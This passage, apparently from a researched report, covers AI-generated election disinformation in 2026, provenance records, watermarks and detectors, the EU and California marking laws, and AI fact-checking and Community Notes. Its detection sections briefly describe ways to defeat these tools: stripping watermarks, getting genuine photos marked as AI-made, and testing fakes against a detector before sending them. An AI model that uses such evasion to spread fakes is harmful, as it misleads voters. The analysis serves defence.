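*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported after the vote that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, had won the Senate race in Texas. Republicans suffered heavy losses in the midterms. These results count against the idea that AI advertisements reliably win elections, but they don't measure the advertisements' effect. The advertisements might have reduced Talarico's margin, or increased it if voters who disliked the fakes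 backed him. Researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the advertisements to find out which happened.

#### AI "news" on YouTube

Other political videos came from people who seem to have mainly wanted money. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes a wave of AI-generated channels with stories of economic collapse in states run by Democrats. In these stories, companies flee California, shops run out of food and teachers quit in large numbers. One channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of Californian stores, a claim CNN debunked in January 2026. Some of the videos had hundreds of thousands of views, and YouTube was still struggling to control the channels in August.

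In September, *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described "ghost creators", a business that hires actors to read AI-written scripts. Their nearly identical, sensational videos attacked Democrats and reached millions of viewers. Viewers who looked for signs of an AI-generated face would find none, because the presenters were real people. Later that week, *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reported that YouTube had taken action against the accounts named in the first article. Reporters had done the work of finding those accounts, and similar channels may have escaped because nobody wrote about them.

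These channels could flood the search results for news about California's economy, because they tell much the same story in slightly different words. A voter who wanted to know whether a local store was closing might have to look past several false reports to find the company's denial. How often this happened would depend on how YouTube ranked the videos and how many people searched, which the view counts don't show.

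Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) describes a large network of political videos presented by experts who do not exist. During Germany's state and local elections, the videos competed for attention with Operation Overload's false accusations against politicians.

#### Views and effects

View counts can be misleading too. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation of AI-made clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appeared to attack Democrats. The Russian operators used bots to inflate view counts on X, so the counts are poor evidence of how many Americans watched.

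Even the number of genuine views doesn't show how many votes a video changed. One person may account for several views, and someone who watches for three seconds may count the same as someone who watches to the end. Many viewers of a video about California can't vote there. Others already intend to vote against Democrats and watch because they enjoy it, so the video may reinforce their opinions without changing their vote.

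A campaign can also reach readers without attracting any followers of its own. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operation tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and that legitimate outlets published some of the material, giving it an audience and credibility. This weakens the argument that the difficulty of distribution will limit the spread of AI falsehoods, though most voters could easily miss a hundred stories scattered across the world.

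None of these counts measures a change in beliefs, turnout or results. A study could measure beliefs by surveying the same voters before and after they saw a set of videos, and turnout by linking data on who saw the videos to public voting records. It would need a large sample, because an effect of half a percentage point could decide a close race but would be very hard to detect. The lack of measured effects in 2026 is therefore consistent with no effect or with a small one that matters in a few places.

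### The last days before a vote

A falsehood does the most damage to an election when voters can act on it but a correction can't reach them in time. If the polls close at 8 pm on Tuesday and fact-checkers need 24 hours to check a claim, they can't finish checking one that first appears after 8 pm on Monday until voting has ended.

| When the falsehood appears | When the correction appears | Time left to spread the correction |
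|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before polling day, 8 pm | The next evening | 13 days |
| Sunday, 8 pm | Monday, 8 pm | 24 hours |
| Monday, 8 pm | Tuesday, 8 pm | None |
| Tuesday, 8 am | Wednesday, 8 am | None: the polls closed 12 hours earlier |

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original claim, and many of them may not be looking for it. A voter can't take back a ballot the way a company can reverse a decision it made in a panic over a rumour, and courts rarely order a new election.

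A flood of claims lengthens the delay when speed matters most. Suppose a false report about a polling place reached the one-checker desk described earlier at 10 am on election day. With 16 claims arriving a day, the desk would typically answer by noon, but with 19 it would answer at 6 pm, after most people had voted.

Attackers also face problems late in a campaign. A late falsehood has little time to spread, so the attacker needs a ready audience or a way to contact voters directly. Most people have made up their minds by then, and in the 2024 US election more than half of voters cast their ballots before election day. But someone who votes two weeks early can still be misled by a falsehood that appeared the night before, even if fact-checkers correct it long before polling day.

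#### Three late fakes

In January 2024, New Hampshire residents received robocalls in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. Schneier and Sanders (2024) recount in *AI and the 2024 US Elections* that the calls urged residents not to vote in the state's primary two days later. The sender could reach voters by telephone without followers or a platform's help. The state's attorney general warned the public the day after the calls, and Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate. Nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the calls.

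Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said the recording was fake. The country was entering a legal "silence" period, when the media had to avoid campaign coverage, which made the recording harder to correct. Šimečka's party lost, and some commentators blamed the fake. But the race had been close for weeks, and no one has shown that the recording changed the outcome.

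In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Connolly quickly denied it and went on to win with 63% of the vote. The claim was unusually easy to refute because she could say that she was still running. A denial would have helped Šimečka less, because a politician who had plotted to rig an election would also deny it.

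All three were single fakes, and none needed a flood to work. A flood could add to the harm by keeping fact-checkers busy or by making people suspicious of the correction.

#### Missing a genuine notice

Suppose a burst pipe closes a polling station on election morning, and the election office posts a new address. Voters who have already seen five fake notices about polling stations may ignore the real one. This would be a clear case of cognitive denial-of-service, but nobody seems to have documented one in a recent election.

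Voters are less vulnerable to false information about voting when they can look up the correct details themselves. An election office can publish dates, opening hours and addresses weeks ahead, and send late changes by post or text message to the people affected. This takes staff time, which small offices may not have, particularly if they are also answering many records requests. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that officials surveyed before the midterms worried mainly about the accuracy of AI-generated election information and about AI content weakening public trust in elections.

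More voters now get election information from AI. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI summaries in search results seem to be much more widely used. Xinhua reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about 40% of respondents had received election details from these summaries, many perhaps without deciding to consult AI.

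Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on who was eligible to vote and on when, where and how to do it. About 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, though accuracy was lower for questions in Spanish. If each of the 8% of adults who used a chatbot had asked one such question, between one adult in 250 and one in 150 would have received a wrong answer. Many of those errors would be harmless, and voters might notice others in time, but a Spanish speaker who asked on polling day would have had a greater risk of going to the wrong place.

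Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. A voter who asks about a familiar myth will probably get a sound answer, because people have been debunking it for years. But if a clip first appears the night before the vote, the voter may have to decide what to do before anyone has checked it.

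## Provenance records, watermarks and detectors

Provenance records, watermarks and detectors could help checkers cope with many more claims by quickly sorting them first. A provenance record is a history of where a file came from and how it changed. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company puts in its output, and a detector is software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. These tools can give an answer in seconds or minutes, whereas a full check may take a day. But the answer is about an item's origin, so a checker may still have to find out whether the item is true.

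### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Sony and the Associated Press. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives the example of someone taking a photograph with a camera or phone that supports the standard. The device does four things:

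1. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.
2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, which include the hash, a thumbnail of the picture and details of the camera.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
4. It embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.

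A camera normally signs its pictures with a key stored inside it, and an AI company signs its generator's pictures with the company's own key. A certificate links the key to the signer's name, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue certificates. The certificates go to makers of hardware and software, so a signature usually identifies a device or program, not the person who took the picture.

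Anyone with suitable software can check the photograph in a moment. The software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record, then checks the signature and confirms that the certificate was valid when the device signed. The check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record since then. With a time-stamp from a trusted service, the check still works years later, after the certificate has expired.

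Few photographs are published unedited. An editing program that supports the standard keeps the original record and adds a new signed record of the changes. An editor can also remove details that might endanger a witness, and the new record then includes a note that something is missing.

The record is metadata stored in the file alongside the image. Many platforms discard metadata when they process an upload, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A checker then can't distinguish the image from one that never had a record. The signer can guard against this by keeping a copy of the record in an online repository. A viewer's software can look it up there using a fingerprint computed from the image's appearance, or an invisible watermark that holds a reference to the record. Fingerprints can survive resizing and other small changes, but they can also match a near-duplicate of the image. The method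 works only if somebody stored the record in advance and the viewer's software searches for it.

### How SynthID marks a picture

A watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is part of the image. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the watermarking system Google DeepMind built for Google's AI-generated images. By then, the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

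After a generator finishes a picture, a separate neural network called an encoder makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see. A second network, the decoder, checks for the pattern those changes leave. It needs only the picture, not the unmarked original or the prompt. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any generator. The mark can also carry a short code with more information about the picture's origin.

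A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer code is harder to recover from a damaged image. Designers also have to decide how strong a signal must be before the decoder reports a mark. In their tests, Gowal and colleagues set this threshold so that the decoder would wrongly report a mark in one in a thousand unmarked images.

In October 2025 only selected testers could use Google's checking service. Now anyone can upload a picture or video to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask whether AI made it. In a 2026 guide to such tools, the EBU, an association of European public broadcasters, reports that OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, Google's watermark. OpenAI's checking tool accepts still images and audio but not video. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner has its own tool. Each company's tool is meant for content from that company's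 products, so someone who doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try several.

Heavy compression or editing can make a SynthID watermark unreadable. The EBU found that Google's tool failed to detect the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. People have also published software that they say removes the watermark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

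They also consider forgery, in which an attacker adds a false mark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. An attacker may not need to forge the mark, because SynthID marks pictures that Google's tools have altered as well as those they have created. Someone could ask Gemini to brighten a genuine photograph of a bombed school and then cite the mark as evidence that the picture is AI-generated.

Unlike image watermarks, which alter pixels, text watermarks rely on word choice. The model slightly favours certain words when several would do, and software checks the whole passage for that preference. A short comment contains too few such choices for a reliable result, and a second model can remove the pattern by rewording the text. Watermarks are therefore a weak defence against AI-written letters, emails and public comments.

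### What a detector estimates

Generators leave unintended traces in their output, such as unusual statistical patterns in the pixels. Developers train a detector on many AI-made and genuine items to tell them apart, and it then scores each new item. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which appeared in summer 2026 and is meant for broadcasters and news agencies, scores every frame and then estimates the probability that the whole video is synthetic. It doesn't need a watermark, so it can examine a video from any company's generator, including one that a propagandist chose because it doesn't add a watermark.

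Up-to-date error rates for such detectors are scarce. The EBU reports only "mixed results" with a demonstration version of Nvidia's detector. One of the more realistic tests, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used fakes that people had shared online in 2024. The best commercial detectors were right about four times in five on images and video, and nearly nine times in ten on audio. Freely available detectors did far worse than they had on older test collections. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so these results can't show how well a current detector would recognise a current fake, but they are a good reason to distrust figures that a company obtained on its own test material.

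A detector's errors can also fall mainly on one group. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that seven text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do much better, but a desk that relied on a detector's average error rate could still lose most of its reports from people writing in a second language.

Unaided readers are also poor at this task. In Loth and colleagues' experiment, participants recognised 58.4% of the AI-written texts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised only 44.6% of the AI-written texts that were true, perhaps because they took accuracy as a sign of a human author.

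### One detector, two different results

Suppose the desk described earlier, with 190 fabricated claims, ten genuine ones and time for 20 checks, gets a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims. If the desk sets aside everything the detector flags, about 9.5 fakes and 9.5 genuine claims remain on average. The desk can check all 19 and so reach almost every genuine claim, whereas 20 checks chosen at random from the original 200 would reach about one. If the detector caught only 80% of fakes, about 48 claims would remain, and 20 checks would reach about four genuine ones.

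The same detector does much worse on a social media feed of a million items, of which 1% are synthetic. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic items, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones.

| | Desk | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items | 190 of 200 | 10,000 of 1,000,000 |
| Synthetic items flagged | about 180 | 9,500 |
| Genuine items flagged | fewer than 1 | 49,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | more than 99% | 16% |

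A platform that labelled every flagged item would label almost 50,000 genuine posts as AI. If it instead sent all 59,000 flagged items to the 20-a-day desk, checking them would take about eight years, even if the desk worked every day. Catching every fake would barely help, because 83% of the flags would still be wrong. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector flagged only one genuine item in a thousand, the rate that Gowal and colleagues used in their watermark tests, about 91% of its flags would be right.

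An attacker who can use the detector may also test fakes before sending them. If each attempt costs a cent and has a 5% chance of passing, a fake that passes costs about 20 cents. The attacker could then send the desk 190 such fakes for $38. As a partial defence, Gowal and colleagues mention limiting how often people can submit items for testing.

### Real pictures with false captions, and true claims with fake pictures

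The desk example assumes that AI made every fabricated claim and none of the genuine ones. Suppose half the fakes are instead old videos with new captions, which a detector should pass because the footage is real. About 105 claims would then remain, and 20 checks would reach fewer than two genuine ones. If three of the ten genuine claims came from people who had used AI to translate or tidy up their reports, the detector would probably discard all three.

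A watermark can show that AI made or edited a picture, but not whether the claim posted with it is true. In November 2026, someone on X shared a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened and said the brace had caused his death. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, reports that a thirty-second SynthID check found the watermark. But Kennedy did wear a brace. An auction house had published a photograph of it, and a medical review describes its role in the assassination as disputed.

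Content Credentials have the same limit. A signed photograph of a real fire can carry a caption that blames the wrong people. If the caption gives a false date, the signed record can expose it, which helps against recycled footage. But someone can photograph an AI image on a screen with a signing camera. The record would then correctly state that the camera took the picture, and the AI image's watermark might no longer be readable. This limit is reflected in C2PA's own principles, under which designers should check whether a record belongs to a file and is free from tampering, without judging whether the record is "good" or "bad".

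Missing credentials are weak evidence that a photograph is fake while most genuine photographs also lack them. Suppose a checker thinks a photograph is as likely to be fake as genuine, and that no fake carries valid credentials. If only 5% of genuine photographs carry them, their absence raises the chance of a fake from 50% to 51%. If 90% did, their absence would raise it to 91%. An honest witness whose old phone can't add credentials would then be harder to believe.

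### Adoption and audits

C2PA says more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. That figure doesn't measure how many photographs carry them. Leica introduced the first camera with the feature in 2023, and Sony and Nikon later added it to some professional models. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, add credentials to every photograph taken with their built-in camera app, but most photographs come from older devices.

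A signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image from another source. The camera could combine two exposures into one picture, and it signed the result without checking where both exposures came from.

AI companies have adopted marks faster than camera makers have, but platforms often ignore or delete them. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-made.

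The same month, Indicator reported on 516 AI-generated images and videos that it had posted on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly missed items made with their own tools.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit of more than 200 items in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

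Part of the problem is that companies label AI-generated content in different ways. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records, while Meta AI writes a label in an older metadata format. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports that Instagram recognised some of Meta's images from this label, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. This should be easy to fix, though IPTC maintains the older format and so has an interest in platforms reading it.

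Companies' tools for recognising their own output have gaps too. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August 2026 study conducted with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven of the 13 companies seemed to have no dedicated public tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. The EBU cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta said that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

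These audits used ordinary AI content that nobody had tried to disguise, so determined propagandists would probably avoid labels more often. Even if all 13 companies had working tools, a person would need nearly 22 hours to check 200 claims with every tool, at thirty seconds per check. A desk would need software that sent every item to all the tools automatically.

### How labels change what people believe

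If only some false items have labels, people may assume that someone has checked the rest. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and two colleagues called this the "implied truth effect" in a 2020 paper. In one of their experiments, people who saw no labels said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines said they would consider sharing 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without one.

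Incomplete labelling could therefore do as much harm as good. If those rates held when a third of false headlines carried warnings, people would share about 29.5% of all false headlines, practically the same as with no warnings. Platforms also labelled a third of AI items in Indicator's first audit. The comparison is rough because the experiment's warnings were about truth, not AI. The size of the effect may also depend on how many headlines carry a warning.

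The researchers also tried labeling some true headlines as true. People in that group would share 26.9% of the unlabeled false headlines, fewer than when no headlines had labels. Once some headlines were marked true, people no longer took a missing label as a sign that a headline was accurate.

Labels about AI can also reduce belief in true stories. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-written as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false, and whether or not AI had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Many participants seem to have assumed that AI had done all the work unsupervised. A reporter who used AI to translate an accurate story could lose readers' trust because of an honest label.

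In a 2023 study of 595 people in the United States and Britain, Kevin Feng and colleagues found that seeing a provenance record, which shows a picture's history, often made people doubt deceptive images. This was especially true when the record showed that someone had combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, people sometimes disbelieved honest images too. Records often break by accident, so a platform that displayed every broken record as a warning would cast doubt on genuine photographs.

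All three studies measured what people said about items in an experiment. The studies don't show how people react after seeing such labels every day for a year, when they may stop noticing them.

### Marking duties in the EU and California

The EU and California have both turned mostly voluntary promises into legal duties, but their rules differ in what they cover and who must follow them.

| Who has the duty | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | California's AI Transparency Act |
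|---|---|---|
| Companies that provide AI generators | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it |
| People and organisations that use AI systems | Disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text | None |
| Large online platforms | None | From 1 January 2027, detect and show provenance data, and avoid removing it |
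| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | None | From 1 January 2028, put a hidden mark in recordings by default on new models |

In the EU, the duties began on 2 August 2026, with one delay granted by the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July. As Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* (2026) explains, companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new generators. The delay didn't cover the duty to disclose deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

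In the EU, much synthetic content needs only a mark that software can read, so a person looking at it may see nothing. The duty to tell people that AI generated or altered something covers deepfakes and certain text, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it before publication and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it, according to Usercentrics (2026), a company that sells privacy software. The EBU's guide is therefore too broad in saying that all AI-generated or modified content now needs a label in the EU.

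A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories. Black Forest Labs, whose Flux generator Operation Overload used, has signed too. But people can run some versions of Flux on their own computers and switch the marking off. The laws will therefore probably do more to mark ordinary AI content than to expose propaganda.

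California's law also took effect on 2 August. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the original version, which applied to generators with more than a million monthly users and required companies to offer a visible label as well as the hidden mark. On 30 September, an amendment, SB 1000, removed the user threshold and the visible-label requirement. The news organisation CalMatters (2026) reproduces the text. Legislators argued that conflicting visible and hidden information would damage trust.

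As the law now stands, the hidden mark must record the company, the generator, the time, and whether AI created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Cropping, resizing and adjusting the colours don't count as alterations that need a mark, so a company would not have to mark a genuine photograph that someone had only brightened. Violations carry a penalty of $5,000 a day, but only public authorities can sue.

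The law's most useful provision for a busy desk may be that each company must let other software use its checking tool directly. A desk could then send an item to many tools at once. Attackers could do the same with their fakes, although companies may set reasonable limits to prevent misuse.

California's rules for platforms, described in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), address the failures that the audits found. Platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to show whether provenance data is available and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly remove that data where keeping it is technically feasible. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Utah and Washington have passed similar provenance requirements. Large platforms may find it easier to keep the records everywhere than to maintain a separate system for a few states.

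### Letting known sources prove themselves

Provenance records work best for senders who want to be identified. If an election office signs a notice that a polling station has moved, a newsroom can confirm within seconds that the office issued it. The office decides where people vote, so confirming the source almost settles the claim. The same applies when a navy reports on its own ship or a candidate announces their own withdrawal.

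A known source can also make missing credentials informative by signing everything it publishes. If the German broadcaster BR24 had signed all its videos and platforms had kept the signatures, Operation Overload's fake BR24 film about the stolen aquarium fish would have stood out because it had none. This approach requires the broadcaster to sign consistently and viewers to have an easy way of seeing the signature, but it doesn't require millions of ordinary people to buy new phones. An invisible watermark could help recover the provenance record when someone reposts a genuine video without its metadata.

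At the desk with 200 claims, suppose four of the ten genuine ones are signed notices from bodies with authority over the matter, and 60 of the fakes imitate organisations that sign everything. Software could confirm the four and reject the 60 almost immediately. That would leave 130 fakes and six genuine claims, and 20 checks would reach about one of the six. The desk would therefore find about five genuine claims instead of one, without guessing whether AI made any of the claims.

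The remaining six come from people with no reputation or certificate, such as a resident who filmed an explosion on an old phone. Requiring signatures would exclude them, and they may have the most urgent news. But the desk no longer needs to check the election office, so it can use all 20 of its checks on strangers.

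## Using AI to check more claims

AI has made checking far cheaper, but checking a falsehood still costs more than producing it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false or misleading articles and an AI agent check them using its own web searches. The average article cost 1.45 cents to write and an estimated 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The earlier estimate for a one-day human check was about 20,000 times the cost of writing.

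The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169, depending mainly on the cost of running the model that wrote the article. Unlike a human checker, the agent used only public web pages, so it couldn't settle claims that needed an expert's opinion or unpublished data.

### How an AI fact-checking system works

A full system goes through much the same steps as a person:

1. It picks out factual statements that matter enough to check, and skips jokes and opinions.
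2. It looks for an earlier check of the same claim.
3. If it finds none, it searches for evidence on the web, sometimes with reverse image search or maps.
4. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is too thin for a verdict.
5. It writes a short verdict with links to its sources.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a system like this on X for three months, without the matching step. One model, Grok 4 Fast, gathered evidence from the web and from X. Another, GPT-5 mini, decided whether the post needed a correction. It rejected 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7% for lack of evidence. It then wrote a note on each of the rest, and software checked that the links worked and the wording wasn't opinionated. Separating research from writing lets a person see what evidence the system found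 and how the system used it.

### Matching repeated claims

Matching a claim to an earlier check saves the most time at first because it skips all the later steps, including waiting for witnesses and officials to reply. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are repeats, a new check takes a day, and confirming a match takes five minutes. Matching cuts the work from 100 days to about 41, while halving the time for every check would cut it only to 50. The software also doesn't have to judge what is true, since a person has already done that.

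*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a competition to build software that matches social media posts to existing fact-checks, which could be in a different language from the post. It used 28,000 posts and 206,000 claims that professionals had checked. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) sets out a common method, in which software retrieves the checked claims most similar to the post and a language model then judges which are relevant. The second step matters because similar claims can concern different events. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) gives the example of a Spanish post that matches a Portuguese fact-check but is unrelated to an English claim that looks similar.

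Software can also group claims about the same facts. *MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan, 2025) used language models to help group 85,300 fact-checked claims in 78 languages. The same method could help fact-checkers spot reworded copies of a rumour.

An old verdict can be wrong for a new claim, since a report that a bridge has closed may have been false last year and be true today. But the methods used to check earlier claims may still work on new ones. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking health claims that saves lessons from earlier checks, such as looking up the original source of a statistic, and applies them to later ones.

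### Caulfield's 82 photographs

In November 2026 Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, left a new agent running overnight on 82 photographs from X. Some were real, some were fake, and some were real but had misleading captions. Caulfield had tuned the agent on a couple of hundred other examples, but did not guide it through these 82.

One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent could not read the picture's watermark, so it had to rely on other evidence. It found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed that the shelf held copies of the game's Xbox edition, which was not due in North American shops until June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph,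 taken on a film set, and identified the clothes that someone had changed.

Caulfield thought the checks were brilliant and far beyond what most people could do, but wrote that the work "requires human validation". At 15 minutes per photograph, validating all 82 would take about 20 hours, or two and a half working days, compared with 82 days if each check took a day.

The test is an impressive demonstration, but one expert assessed their own system, without a second judge or a published error count. Many of the checks also drew on older debunks, sometimes of the same photograph. A real fact-checking desk should work this way, as Caulfield points out, but the test therefore shows less about how the agent would handle a new story.

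### Controlled tests

Researchers design benchmarks to stop a system from finding an existing fact-check and copying its answer. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) tests agents on claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and limits their web searches by date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a Japanese benchmark that allows evidence only from an approved list of accountable sources and excludes two fact-checking sites. These rules make the benchmarks a test of an agent's research, but they also remove much of the benefit of matching claims to earlier fact-checks. A fact-checking desk could therefore get better results than a benchmark score suggests when claims repeat.

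Fu and colleagues tested their system on 1,200 health posts from X that already had human-written corrections. An AI judge chose the system's correction over the human one 89.6% of the time. In a blind comparison, the judge's choice matched that of the majority of human reviewers 91% of the time. However, X's raters had judged half of the human corrections unhelpful, so many of them were easy to beat.

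The answers used to grade AI checkers can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI. Working without help, the specialists were right about only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. A benchmark based on such experts' verdicts would mark some correct AI answers as mistakes. The researchers instead let an AI checker challenge the benchmark's answer by submitting evidence, and had an auditor decide whether to change it.

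### AI-written Community Notes

AI can speed up the writing of corrections in X's Community Notes, but people still have to approve them. Volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, approved AI systems have been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them.

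AI soon took over much of the writing of Community Notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at X's parent company, report that AI has helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had no human-written proposal.

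#### Whether AI notes are better

Two studies seem to disagree about whether AI notes succeed more often than human ones.

| | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | Notes on the posts one AI system chose |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes that X showed | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes that X showed | 8.9% | 18.0% |

The first column comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers 423,915 notes. AI writers can only propose notes on posts that X offers them, which are mostly ones that users have flagged. People write about anything, including obscure cryptocurrency scams. This difference gives AI an advantage that has little to do with the quality of its notes.

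The second column comes from Li and Bakker, who compared 1,614 notes by their system with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Where a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first. Human notes therefore collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22 for AI notes), which made them more likely to appear. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

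A note that people find helpful isn't necessarily accurate. Among people who found fault with a note, similar shares called AI-written (24.0%) and human-written (22.6%) notes incorrect. They were more likely to consider AI notes unnecessary. The R Street Institute described one note that correctly placed a public figure at a conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because Li and Bakker's system had no reverse image search or watermark reader.

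Quality also varies between AI systems. Of the notes that received a verdict, raters judged 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful, but only 31.6% of those from one AI account.

#### Waiting for ratings

Fu and colleagues report that an AI can draft a health note in under two minutes on average, but that only 13% of the health notes they collected from X had received a verdict from raters. The R Street Institute found that, among notes that received a verdict, the median wait was about six hours, whether AI or a person had written them. If drafting by hand takes two hours, AI would cut the total time to a verdict from about eight hours to about six.

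Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains why good notes get stuck. Leaving out some details, X calculates a note's score as

score = average rating × k/(k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the average is adjusted for the raters' usual generosity and political leanings. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear. That takes an adjusted average of about 0.76 with 10 ratings, but only 0.47 with 50. This rule keeps a few friends from publishing a bad note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte identified notes that would have appeared with more ratings of the same kind. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

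X shows only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Fortune (2025) reported an average delay of 14 days in 2025, down from over 100 in 2022, though the studies may have measured the delay differently. Laprevotte cites earlier research that found notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that a note cuts later reposts by 46%. If both figures apply to the same post, the note prevents only about 9% of its total reposts.

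Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. In a simulation using past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. But notes published under both the new rule and X's existing system appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier under the new rule, because people still had to rate them.

AI can also reduce the number of wasted ratings. Miller and colleagues' system deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, and it produced 52% of public notes using only 22% of all ratings. But it still needs willing raters. Indicator describes research that found that the numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot, Grok. This doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall, but people who can ask a chatbot whether a post is true may have less reason to help check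 it.

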